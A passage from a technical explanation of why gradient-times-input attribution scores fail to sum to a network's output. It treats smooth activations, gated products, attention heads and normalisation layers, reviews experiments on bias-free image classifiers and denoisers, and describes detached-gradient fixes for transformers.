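| SiLU | zσ(z) | −z²σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.731 | −0.197 | 0.439, at z = ±2.40 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | log(1 + eᶻ) − zσ(z) | 1.313 | 0.582 | 0.693, at z = 0 |
| Tanh | tanh z | tanh z − z/cosh² z | 0.762 | 0.342 | approaches 1 for large z |

The GELU row follows from the product rule. The derivative of zΦ(z) is Φ(z) + zφ(z), and multiplying it by z gives zΦ(z) + z²φ(z), which exceeds the output by z²φ(z). The softplus residual is the entropy, in nats, of a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z). It is largest at z = 0, where it equals log 2, about 0.693.

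GELU and SiLU have negative residuals, so the scores exceed the activation's output when z is positive. At z = 1, GELU returns 0.841, but z times its slope is 1.083. At z = −1, GELU returns −0.159, but z times its slope is +0.083 because the slope is also negative there.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) calls a layer approximately homogeneous of degree k if the difference between k times its output and the gradient term never exceeds some bound. The paper uses this definition to study generalisation, but it also applies to the activations in the table. GELU is approximately homogeneous of degree one with a bound of 0.294, and softplus with a bound of 0.693.

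A fixed bound matters less when the activations are large. The residuals of GELU, SiLU and softplus approach zero as z moves away from zero in either direction, because the curves approach ReLU. By contrast, tanh has the saturation problem described in the first section: for large z, its output stays near 1 and its slope is almost zero, so nearly the whole output is residual.

Swish is not homogeneous of order one, because doubling its input from z = 1 to z = 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.731 to 1.762. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as homogeneous of order one, which is true only if the sigmoid factor is held constant, as the paper does when it computes its modified gradients.

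### Products and quotients

Many language models use gated layers, which compute two branches from the same input and multiply them entry by entry. If both branches have degree one, their product has degree two, so its gradient-times-input scores sum to twice the output.

Mehri and colleagues prove a version that includes biases. Suppose the feature and bias scores for each of two branches sum to that branch's output. Then the scores for the product of the branches sum to twice the product's output, because the product rule counts that output once through each branch. The scores for the quotient sum to zero, because the quotient rule gives the denominator's contribution a minus sign.

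The branches x + 1 and x + 2 at x = 3 illustrate both results. Their values are 4 and 5.

| | Output | Score of x | Score of first bias | Score of second bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 20 | 27 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Quotient | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0 |

Adding the biases' scores therefore doesn't make the sum exact, although it does in a ReLU network. LayerNorm without its gain and bias is also a quotient. With ε = 0, its denominator, the standard deviation, has degree one, so the result for quotients applies. With a positive ε, the denominator no longer meets that condition, and Mehri and colleagues prove separately that the sum approaches zero as ε does.

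In practice, one of the two branches often passes through a smooth activation. The SwiGLU layer computes SiLU(u)·v, where u and v are linear in the input. Scaling affects u, v and the sigmoid inside SiLU, so the scores sum to the output multiplied by

2 + u(1 − σ(u)).

At u = 1 this factor is 2.27. It approaches 2 for large positive u and becomes negative when u is below about −2.2.

### Squared ReLU and corrections by a constant

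Squared ReLU, which replaces ReLU(z) with ReLU(z)², has degree two. In the bias-free worked example, the hidden totals at x = (2, 1) were 1, 4 and −1. Squaring the active ones gives 1, 16 and 0, and the output weights 3, 1 and 4 make the output 3 + 16 = 19. The gradient is

3 × 2 × 1 × (1, −1) + 1 × 2 × 4 × (1, 2) = (14, 10),

so the scores are 28 and 10. They sum to 38, twice the output.

Degrees multiply when we compose functions. If g has degree k and h has degree m, then h(g(ax)) = h(aᵏg(x)) = aᵏᵐh(g(x)). A bias-free network with L layers of squared ReLU therefore has degree 2ᴸ, and its scores sum to 2ᴸ times the output, or 4,096 times the output for 12 layers.

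This is again the degree in the input, not in the weights. The formula in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) gives a degree of 3 in the weights for a network with one hidden layer of squared ReLUs. In the example, multiplying each weight by the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight and summing gives 19 for the output weights and 38 for the hidden weights. The total is 57, which is three times the network's output.

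When a network's degree is known, dividing every score by it makes the scores sum exactly to the output. For a zero baseline, the divided scores equal Integrated Gradients, as proved earlier. The division changes only the scale of the scores, so they keep their signs, order and relative sizes.

A single divisor no longer works if the network mixes terms of different degrees. For example, the function x + ReLU(x)² is a squared ReLU with a skip connection. For positive x, its output is x + x² and its score is x + 2x². The score is 1.5 times the output at x = 1 and 1.91 times the output at x = 10. Halving the gradient in the squared branch alone would make the score equal the output, but this requires access to the network's internals.

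A single GELU, s(z), has no fixed degree of homogeneity. The ratio of z·s′(z) to s(z) is 1.29 at z = 1, 1.01 at z = 3 and −0.53 at z = −1. In a layer with thousands of GELUs, the ratio varies between units and changes with the input.

Dividing by the degree cannot correct gradient-times-input attributions for a function that is homogeneous of degree zero, because the divisor would be zero. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* develops a theory for networks that are nearly homogeneous in their weights, and its definition of near-homogeneity excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention for a similar reason. Their outputs are bounded, so they could only be nearly homogeneous of degree zero, where the definition is trivial.

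Multiplying all scores by a common factor can make them sum to the output. In the skip-connection example, this factor is 11.49/3 = 3.83, and the scores become 32.3 and −20.8. They now sum to the output, but they contain no new information about how the normalised branch used the two features. In the LayerNorm example, the scores sum to zero, so no such factor exists. With the final normalisation, the sum is negative and the correction would reverse the sign of every score.

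### Attention

An attention head lets each token in a sequence collect information from the others. For position j it computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors xᵢ:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ.

The weights pᵢⱼ are a softmax over i of match scores qᵢⱼ, so they are positive and add up to 1. Each match score measures how relevant token i is to position j. It is given by qᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀMxⱼ/√d, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two tokens' vectors, M is a learned matrix and d is a fixed dimension. A real head also multiplies the average by a matrix of value weights, but we can leave this step out because it is linear and preserves the sum.

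The input affects yⱼ along two paths. On the value path, the vectors xᵢ enter the average directly. If we hold the weights pᵢⱼ constant, yⱼ is linear in the vectors, so this path's scores sum to yⱼ. The second path goes through the weights. Doubling all the vectors quadruples every match score, which makes the softmax concentrate more weight on the best-matching tokens.

To find what the second path adds, scale all the vectors by a. The match scores have degree two, so at a = 1 they change at the rate 2qᵢⱼ. A softmax weight changes in proportion to the amount by which its own score's rate exceeds the weighted average rate, so pᵢⱼ changes at the rate 2pᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − q̄ⱼ), where q̄ⱼ is the average match score under the weights. Multiplying by xᵢ and summing over the tokens gives

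rate of change of yⱼ = yⱼ + 2 Σᵢ pᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − q̄ⱼ)xᵢ = yⱼ + 2 Covⱼ(q, x).

The last term is the covariance between match scores and token vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. The head's Euler residual is therefore −2 Covⱼ(q, x).

Ali and colleagues state the result for the scores. The sum before the head equals the sum after it plus

2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

They expect the covariance to be nonzero in general, because the match scores are themselves a function of the token vectors.

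Their proposition also assumes that the match scores and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights, which they say serves mainly to simplify the equation. This would force the head's output to be zero, because the output is the average of the token vectors under these weights. But the result holds without the assumption. Their appendix then has two separate terms in place of 2 Covⱼ(q, x), one with centred match scores and one with centred token vectors. Each term equals Covⱼ(q, x), because centring either variable is enough to make the average product a covariance.

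The derivation requires the match scores to have degree two. Many heads add a bias to the queries, the transformed vectors xⱼ that the head compares with the tokens. The bias adds a degree-one part to the match scores, and that part enters the covariance term with a factor of 1 instead of 2. The factor is also 1 if the queries come from a separate sequence that receives no attribution scores.

In a small example, the tokens are the single numbers 2 and 1 instead of vectors, M and d are 1, and the second token collects information. The match scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the weights are 0.731 and 0.269.

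| | Score of first token | Score of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value path only | 1.46 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Both paths | 1.86 | 0.27 | 2.12 |

Gradient-times-input exceeds the head's output of 1.73 by 0.39, or 23%. This excess is twice the covariance, which is 0.731 × 0.269 × (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 0.197.

The covariance is zero if all tokens have the same match score or if one token receives all the weight. With tokens of 6 and 3 in the example, the match scores are 18 and 9, and the first token receives 99.99% of the weight. The output is 6.00 and the attributions sum to 6.01. The gap between the two can be much larger in heads that spread their attention over tokens with different match scores and different vectors.

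Some models apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys. With ε = 0, scaling the input leaves the attention scores unchanged, so the head is homogeneous of degree one and its gradient-times-input attributions sum exactly to its output. The gradient still passes through the attention weights and changes the individual attributions, but these effects sum to zero across the tokens.

The residuals also interact. Suppose an attention head is the branch g in x + g(RMSNorm(x)). Its covariance term changes the sum of the scores just after the normalisation. But with ε = 0 the branch contributes nothing to the sum at x, whatever g is, so removing only the covariance term would leave that sum equal to the skip connection's share.

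## Experiments with convolutional networks trained with and without biases

In the worked examples, biases accounted for between almost none and nearly all of the output. To find out how much biases matter in real networks, researchers have trained networks without them, deleted them from trained networks, and shrunk them gradually during further training. These interventions have very different effects, so results for one don't carry over to the others.

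### ImageNet classifiers trained without biases

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, once with biases and once without. They compared each network's gradient-times-input scores with its Integrated Gradients scores from a zero baseline. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images whose correct class is among the five with the highest logits.

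| Network | Top-5 accuracy, biases | Top-5 accuracy, no biases | Difference from Integrated Gradients, biases | Difference from Integrated Gradients, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered the three networks' accuracy by 0.67, 0.19 and 1.44 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues trained each network only once, because they expected little variation between runs and wanted to save computing power. They also tried a small fully connected network that predicts from 118 medical attributes whether a person will be alive ten years later. Removing its biases had almost no effect on its performance, averaged over 200 small samples of the data.

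The ResNet-50 variant almost certainly had no batch normalisation. Hesse and colleagues trained it with the published code for Fixup, a method that chooses starting weights so that normalisation layers are unnecessary. The difference also fell to 0.0%, which would not have happened if batch normalisation's stored means had been acting as biases. AlexNet and VGG16 have no batch normalisation in their standard forms either, so the table does not show what happens to batch-normalised networks, which include the usual ResNet-50.

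### What the difference measures

For each feature, Hesse and colleagues divided the absolute difference between the two scores by the absolute value of the Integrated Gradients score. They then averaged over all features and images:

mean of |IGᵢ − xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ| / |IGᵢ|.

An attribution of all zeros would differ from Integrated Gradients by exactly 100%, and by this measure gradient-times-input on the ordinary VGG16 was hardly closer. But the average gives every pixel the same weight, so large relative differences at pixels with tiny scores can dominate it.

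The measure also doesn't give the share of the output that gradient-times-input leaves out. In the worked example with biases, the gradient-times-input scores were 0 and 3, and the Integrated Gradients scores were −3 and 4.5. The relative differences are 100% and 33%, which average 67%. The bias share was 12.5 of the total output of 15.5, or 81%. If we change the output bias from 1 to −11.5, the output falls to 3, and the gradient-times-input scores sum to it exactly. Neither attribution changes, so the mean difference is still 67%.

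The large differences in the table therefore show that the gradient in ordinary classifiers changes a great deal between the zero image and the photograph, not that 79% to 98% of the logit is missing from the sum.

Hesse and colleagues attribute the small differences in the bias-free networks to the numerical approximation of the integral. But the gradient of such a network is constant along the ray, so even a coarse approximation should be exact except at the origin. Rounding probably contributes too, since it can switch a neuron on or off when its total is close to zero.

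The practical benefit of this agreement is speed. Hesse and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training to penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. A training step for a ResNet-50 took 0.0086 seconds with gradient-times-input and 1.12 seconds with Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over several baselines (32 here).

### Lowering the contrast

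Hesse and colleagues also multiplied the ImageNet test images by factors below 1. This sharply reduced the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy but did not change the bias-free AlexNet's, as expected from its homogeneity and as Geng and colleagues found for other networks.

Reducing the contrast of a photograph of a reflex camera to 0.3 times the original multiplied the bias-free network's attribution map by a constant. The map from the network with biases changed visibly, and it differed from the Integrated Gradients map at both contrasts.

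The identity f(ax; b) = a·f(x; b/a) explains why the ordinary network is so sensitive to contrast. Multiplying the input by 0.3 has the same effect on the ranking of the classes as multiplying every bias by about 3.3. A low-contrast test therefore makes the biases larger relative to the input than they were in training, and a network may fail it even if it would work well without biases.

### The cost in batch-normalised networks

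In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) mainly study a new kind of neuron, but for comparison they also trained eleven common architectures without biases in the convolutions and normalisation layers. They report how much the accuracy of their own networks differed from that of the ordinary networks, first with biases and then without. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the accuracy lost by removing the biases. The table shows ImageNet top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the class with the highest logit is correct.

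| Network | Biases | No biases | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.4% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 72.2% | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.5% | 2.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 70.1% | 7.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 73.4% | 4.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.4% | 1.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 71.4% | 5.7 |

Across all eleven networks, the versions without biases score 0.8 to 7.3 points lower than the versions with them, with a median difference of 1.6. Böhle and colleagues describe the benefit of biases as minor, which fits the median but not the result for ResNet-101. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they took the figures for networks with biases from published results and trained the networks without biases themselves.

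The largest drops in accuracy probably come from difficulties in training rather than limits on what a bias-free network can represent. Without biases, ResNet-101 is less accurate than ResNet-34, although a deeper residual network can match a shallower one if its extra layers add nothing. Böhle and colleagues' version of ResNet-101, which also has no bias parameters, reached 76.3% accuracy.

### Deleting biases after training

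Grabska-Barwińska tested more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers after setting their biases to zero without further training. Their weights therefore could not adapt to the missing biases, unlike the weights of a network trained without biases.

The effect of deleting the biases depended on batch normalisation. Deletion destroyed the performance of most of the modern classifiers, and every network that suffered badly used batch normalisation. The six networks without it (AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of Inception V1) kept almost all of their accuracy, and only one lost more than 1%. The paper's main text identifies that network as CaffeNet, but the supplement identifies it as the Caffe version of Inception V1.

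Deleting the constant has a larger effect with batch normalisation because the constant includes the stored mean. In the earlier example with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, an input of 1 becomes −1 with the constant and 0.5 without it, so a ReLU that should be off is on. In a deep network this happens in many channels at once, and each layer passes the errors on to the next.

Grabska-Barwińska found that deleting the biases of the six robust networks scaled the logits for all 1,000 classes by a roughly constant factor below 1. The ranking of the classes therefore hardly changed, but the probabilities became more even. High accuracy after deletion doesn't imply that the biases contributed only a small share of each logit.

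She also multiplied the pixel values by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. VGG16, VGG19 and one version of Inception V1 were robust to factors of up to 100. For the VGG networks, using a large factor is nearly the same as deleting the biases, because multiplying the input by 100 has the same effect on the ranking as dividing every bias by 100.

AlexNet and CaffeNet tolerated the deletion of their biases but were less robust to scaling. Both contain local response normalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity that depends on neighbouring channels. This layer isn't homogeneous of degree one, so the gradient-times-input scores of these versions don't sum to the output even after the biases are deleted. The PyTorch version of AlexNet that Hesse and colleagues trained omits the layer.

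### Shrinking the biases gradually

Grabska-Barwińska then removed the biases from VGG16 and ResNet-50 more slowly. She reduced them a little at a time, training the network for at least 200 steps at each level to reproduce the original network's outputs. In ResNet-50 she also reduced the stored means and learned offsets of batch normalisation, but kept the gains and variances fixed.

VGG16 recovered its performance fully and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of it. Since ResNet-50 recovered, its earlier failure when all its biases were removed at once doesn't show that it needs biases to classify photographs. Its remaining loss was also smaller than the 2.6 points that Böhle and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost when they trained it without biases from the start. The two experiments used different code and training methods, but together they suggest that biases matter more for training a ResNet-50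 than for what it computes afterwards.

The bias-free ResNet-50 can be used to check directly that each layer's activation scores sum to the output when there are no biases. Grabska-Barwińska calculated these sums at the input and 17 layers for one photograph of a gazelle. In the original network, the gazelle logit was 18.3, but the sums differed greatly from it and many were negative. In the bias-free version, the logit and all the sums were 20.2.

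She suggests that the negative sums arise because biases let a network pass on a positive signal through negative weights. For example, a neuron with weight −1 and bias 10 turns an input of 3 into 7. If the next layer multiplies this by −1 and adds 10, the result is 3 again. The input's gradient-times-input score is 3, but the hidden activation's score is −7, and the next layer's bias adds 10 to give the output of 3. Without biases, a ReLU can pass on a positive input only through a positive weight.

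Removing the biases changed the attributions in ResNet-50 much more than in VGG16. In VGG16, the correlation between the maps from the original and bias-free networks was above 0.95 at every layer. In ResNet-50, it was high only in the top two layers and fell to about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer. The attributions for the bias-free ResNet-50 sum exactly to its output, but they may be a poor guide to how the original network classified the same image, even though the two networks are almost equally accurate.

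### How much of a prediction the biases explain

A classifier's prediction depends on differences between logits, so a bias contribution that is the same for every class doesn't affect it. Böhle and colleagues therefore measured how much of the difference between the two highest logits came from biases. They divided the difference between the two classes' bias contributions by the difference between their logits. A ratio of 1 means that the biases account for the predicted class's whole lead, and a negative ratio means that they add more to the runner-up's logit than to the predicted class's.

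ResNet-20 models with different normalisation layers were trained on CIFAR-10. With batch or instance normalisation, the biases explained most of the top class's lead over the runner-up. With LayerNorm, the biases were not decisive. With PositionNorm, which normalises the channels at each image position separately, they appeared to favour the runner-up.

These networks use B-cos neurons, the paper's main subject, instead of ordinary ones. A B-cos neuron scales its weight vector to length one and multiplies the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. Scaling the input doesn't change the cosine, so the neuron has degree one. But the paper's attributions treat the cosine as a constant, while ordinary gradient-times-input differentiates it.

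Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 0) and receives the input (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3, and the cosine between the weights and the input is 0.6. If the neuron multiplies the sum by the cosine once, its output is 1.8. Treating the cosine as constant gives the two input coordinates scores of 1.8 and 0, while ordinary gradient-times-input gives 2.95 and −1.15. Both pairs sum to 1.8, but in a network with biases, the two methods can leave out different amounts of the output. The measurement shows that biases can determine a prediction, but its ratios do not exactly equal the Euler residual.

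Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, likewise conclude that biases contribute noticeably to correct predictions. They propose an algorithm that passes each layer's bias back to that layer's inputs, to attribute the bias share alongside the gradient. According to a 2024 review by a different group, Wang and colleagues, a network in one of the 2019 experiments classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly using only the bias share of each logit, whereas guessing would give 1%.

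The image determines which biases reach the output, so the bias share can carry information about the image even though no bias depends on it. If the bias share were the same for every image, the network would always choose the same class.

Biases can contribute an even larger share of the output in networks that produce an image or a shape. Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SpecXAI*, trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on pictures of randomly rotated white squares. In the version with biases, the biases produced most of the square, and the part linear in the input only corrected its edges. The version without biases had to produce the whole square from the input and learned a quite different solution. In a larger autoencoder for three-dimensional shapes such as cars, the biases of the last two layers also produced most of the reconstruction.

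This is probably because the inputs resemble one another. If every picture contains a square in roughly the same place, a network can store the common part in its biases and use the input only for the rotation. Druc and colleagues found that the last layer's bias resembled the main pattern in the dataset, a disc. The bias share in such a network depends on how much the examples have in common, so it can't be used to estimate the share in an ImageNet classifier.

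### Substitutes for biases

The proof about networks with two hidden layers showed that a bias-free network can build a substitute for a constant from its input. Böhle and colleagues found that training can produce something similar. Some of their bias-free classifiers used the edges of the image, which are present in every photograph, to raise every class's logit by a large amount. Features of the object then lowered the logits of the wrong classes.

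The attributions still summed to the logit and correctly showed that much of it came from the edges. However, a bright strip along the top of the picture does little to explain why the network recognised a dog. Subtracting the average logit over all classes removed the strip, because its contribution was nearly the same for every class. Böhle and colleagues also changed the training targets to discourage this use of edges.

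Their input format can also substitute for a bias. They describe each pixel by six numbers: its red, green and blue values r, g and b, together with 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. They wanted black pixels, which are otherwise all zeros, to be able to receive a score. But because r and 1 − r always sum to 1, an ordinary linear neuron with equal weights on both would output a constant, as in the constant-input trick, but with the constant spread over the pixels. The network has degree one in the six numbers but not in the brightness of the photograph, since darkening a pixel lowers r and raises 1 − r.

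Hesse and colleagues suspect that their bias-free classifiers also compensate, perhaps by averaging within layers, but they didn't test this. If they are right, removing the bias parameters moves some of the bias-like behavior into the features' scores instead of eliminating it.

### Image denoisers

The most direct measurement of the missing part comes from networks that remove noise from photographs. For a ReLU network that maps a noisy image y to a clean one, *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* writes the output as

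f(y) = A_y y + b_y,

where A_y is the matrix of weights described earlier, also called the Jacobian. The vector b_y, which the paper calls the net bias, holds the Euler residual of every output pixel.

The paper reports the length of the net bias b_y for networks trained on different ranges of noise, given as a standard deviation σ on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. In a network trained on noise levels from 0 to 100, the net bias stayed small and grew slightly with the noise. In networks trained only up to 55 or 30, it was small within the training range but grew explosively beyond it, at the same noise levels where their denoising deteriorated. The size of the residual therefore depends on the input as well as the network, and a residual that is small on familiar images may not be small on others.

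The paper tested whether the net bias caused the failure by training four architectures with and without additive constants. The ordinary networks performed well at the noise levels used in training but poorly at others, while the bias-free networks worked far outside their training range. One bias-free network, trained only on noise up to σ = 10, denoised an image well at σ = 90.

Homogeneity makes generalization to higher noise levels plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Because f(y) = 9f(y/9), denoising an image at σ = 90 is equivalent to denoising the same image at a ninth of its contrast with σ = 10, then multiplying the result by 9. The training data included that noise level. It also included low contrast, since photographs contain many nearly uniform areas, but rarely a whole photograph that faint.

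Without the net bias, the output is exactly A_y y. The weights in each row of A_y sum to one, so each denoised pixel is a weighted average of noisy pixels, though some weights are negative. The averaging covers a larger area when there is more noise, but it tends to stop at object boundaries.

The Jacobian as a whole acts roughly like a projection, keeping a small number of patterns that resemble features of the image and discarding nearly everything else. For patches of 1,600 pixels, the effective number of patterns kept is approximately proportional to 1/σ. In a network with biases, the same analysis would leave out b_y.

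More recently, *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* trained a network without biases on noise up to about σ = 64. At σ = 200, the network reduced the mean squared error of the noisy images by a factor of about 18. The paper didn't train a version with biases for comparison, so this result alone doesn't show that removing them was responsible. The procedure also clips noisy pixel values to the permitted range before they reach the network, so the whole procedure doesn't have degree one, although the network does.

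The paper also uses the network to generate images, with a sampling method by Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli that is closely related to diffusion models. These models start from noise and remove it in many small steps. The method relies on an identity, often called Tweedie's formula, for the denoiser D with the smallest possible mean squared error:

D(y) − y = σ² ∇ log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability density of noisy images. The change that the denoiser makes to y thus points towards more probable images, and repeated small changes can turn noise into a picture. The noise level falls along the way, so it helps to have a single network that works at many levels without being told which one applies. The same network, without retraining, also filled in missing parts of images and sharpened blurred ones. The sampler uses D(y) itself, not the attribution scores, so it benefits from homogeneity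 but doesn't directly need the exact sum.

Tweedie's formula would also require D to be the gradient of some function. If it were, Euler's identity would give that function, up to a constant, as ½ y·D(y), because a function whose gradient has degree one has degree two. But D can only be a gradient if its Jacobian is symmetric, meaning that noisy pixel j affects clean pixel i exactly as much as noisy pixel i affects clean pixel j. The paper measured the difference between the Jacobian and its transpose as 0.93 times the size of the Jacobian, compared with 0 for a symmetric matrix. No such function therefore exists for the trained network, and D(y) − y is only a local estimate of the direction towards more probable images. The exact sum of the attribution scores doesn't depend on this symmetry.

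## Measurements on transformers, and gradients with parts held constant

Many current language models have no biases in their linear layers, but their gradient-times-input scores still don't sum to the output, because the models also contain the normalisation layers, smooth activations and attention heads described earlier. Several groups have measured the difference between the sum and the output in trained transformers. Some have also restored the exact sum by treating parts of the network as constants when they compute the gradient.

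### Language models without biases

A language model converts each input token into an embedding and computes an output vector, which a final linear layer converts into one logit for each possible next token. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (an earlier version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*), Golden (2025) tested whether the gradient and the input embeddings are enough to rebuild the output vector. For each token, Golden computed the matrix of derivatives of the output vector with respect to the token's embedding and multiplied it by the embedding, then added the results over all tokens. This is gradient-times-input for every entry of the output vector at once.

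The test covered two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with the input "The bridge out of Marin is the". In all six models, the gradient-times-input attributions did not sum to the output.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports the same problem at a single normalisation layer. The paper reads a token's logit from a hidden vector h by applying a linear map, then RMSNorm, then the output weights. The aim was to remove from h a direction that carries the logit and observe the effect. The exact gradient was unusable for this because RMSNorm leaves it with no component along h. The scores of h's entries therefore sum to zero, and projecting the gradient's direction out of h removes nothing.

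### Summed scores plotted against outputs

Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores and the network's output for many inputs to two transformers. Each point is one input, and it lies on the diagonal if the sum equals the output. One transformer classified film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The other classified MNIST digits, with each image converted into a graph of small patches, and reached 97.2% accuracy.

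The gradient-times-input sums reflected the outputs poorly. On MNIST they were "almost anticorrelated", meaning that higher outputs tended to come with lower sums. Ali and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it. In the earlier example with a final normalisation layer, the output was 1.34 and the scores summed to −0.11. That example shows how such a layer can reverse the sign for one input, but it doesn't explain why the relationship should be reversed across a dataset.

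These sums run over the vectors that enter the first layer, each of which combines a token's embedding with a position embedding for its place in the sequence. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that the sum doesn't equal the model's output if it includes only the token embeddings' share. The position embedding is the same whichever token fills the position, so it acts as a bias added to the token embedding. Models such as Llama 3 avoid this particular constant because they encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads.

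### Which factors to hold constant

Ali and colleagues restore the sum with a small change to the code. The PyTorch library's detach() function returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Applying it to a factor inside the network doesn't change the output, but it makes the backward pass treat that factor as a constant, which produces a detached gradient.

Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators. Mehri and colleagues also correct smooth activations and gated products in their LibraGrad method. Square brackets in the table mark what the backward pass holds constant.

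| Component | Output | Backward pass uses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Σ pᵢⱼ xᵢ | Σ [pᵢⱼ] xᵢ |
| LayerNorm | (x − mean) / √(ε + variance) | (x − mean) / [√(ε + variance)] |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | z[Φ(z)] |
| SiLU | zσ(z) | z[σ(z)] |
| Gated product | uv | ½u[v] + ½[u]v |

If the attention weights are held constant, only the value path of an attention head contributes to the scores, and these scores sum to the head's output, as in the earlier two-token example.

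LayerNorm is linear apart from its learned bias when its denominator is held fixed. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts relevance propagation to several kinds of vision transformer, includes a guard that serves the same purpose as fixing the denominator. The guard prevents scale-invariant normalisation layers from silently reducing the scores in deep layers to zero.

For GELU at z = 1, the ordinary slope gives a score of 1.083, while holding the gate Φ(1) fixed gives 0.841, which equals the output. The gate is the ratio of the activation's output to its input. Ancona and colleagues showed that relevance propagation uses this same ratio in place of the derivative, so taking the gradient with the gate detached is another way to compute a form of relevance propagation.

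The gradient of a gated product must be halved because the product rule counts the output once through each branch. Programmers can do this by adding half of the product to a detached copy of that half, which leaves the value unchanged but lets only one half contribute to the gradient. If a branch contains a SiLU, as in SwiGLU layers, the SiLU's sigmoid factor must also be held constant.

### Why the remaining map is linear

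Suppose we fix all the bracketed factors at the values they take for one particular input x*. Each component then multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and may add a bias. A chain of such components is affine, and so is the sum of a chain and a skip connection. The whole network becomes

F(x) = Ax + c,

where A contains the detached gradients and c is the combined contribution of the biases. At x*, every fixed factor has its true value, so F(x*) equals the real output f(x*), and

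f(x*) = Ax* + c.

If the network has no biases, c is zero and the detached gradient-times-input scores sum exactly to the output. If it has biases, the full-gradient decomposition of F adds a score for each one, and all the scores together sum to the output. Mehri and colleagues prove this component by component, showing that composition and addition preserve the property.

In the earlier skip-connection example, the output is x₁ plus 10 times the first entry of RMSNorm(x). At x = (3, 4) the output is 11.49, but the ordinary scores are 8.43 and −5.43, which sum to only 3. With the denominator held fixed at 3.54, the gradient is (1 + 10/3.54, 0) = (3.83, 0), and the scores become 11.49 and 0, which sum to the output.

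On the film reviews, Ali and colleagues needed 0.012 seconds per explanation with the detached gradient and 0.017 seconds with the ordinary one, because detaching leaves less to compute in the backward pass.

Requiring an exact sum doesn't determine how to split the credit for a product, though. Mehri and colleagues prove that any two weights that add up to 1 give an exact sum, just as ½ and ½ do. If u = 2x₁ and v = 3x₂, the product uv at (1, 1) is 6. Halving gives each feature a score of 3, while holding u constant gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 6. Golden likewise holds the whole activated branch of SwiGLU layers constant, which gives all the credit to the other branch.

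### Errors on seven vision transformers

Mehri and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the predicted class's logit and the sum of the scores, using 100 ImageNet images and seven vision transformers. Their FullGrad is the full-gradient decomposition itself, without the absolute values and rescaling that Srinivas and Fleuret apply in their visualisations. For Integrated Gradients, they measured the error relative to a zero baseline. They also report results for Ali and colleagues' method and for AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation that also passes scores through the attention weights.

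| Model | Gradient-times-input | Integrated Gradients | FullGrad | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | Repaired FullGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 13.6 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 29.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| EVA2-S | 8.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 1,233.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| BEiT2-L | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.8 | 139.4 | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| FlexiViT-L | 7.1 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP-L | 9.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 69.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
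| CLIP-H | 1.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| DeiT3-H | 8.6 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 18.1 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Average | 8.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 216.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

The errors are in units of the logit. An attribution of all zeros would have an error as large as the logit, but Mehri and colleagues don't list the logits, so we can't convert the errors into percentages.

Adding the bias scores makes the sum exact in a ReLU network, but in these transformer measurements it raised the average error from 8.3 to 11.0, because the derivatives with respect to the biases pass through the same normalisation layers, activations and attention heads.

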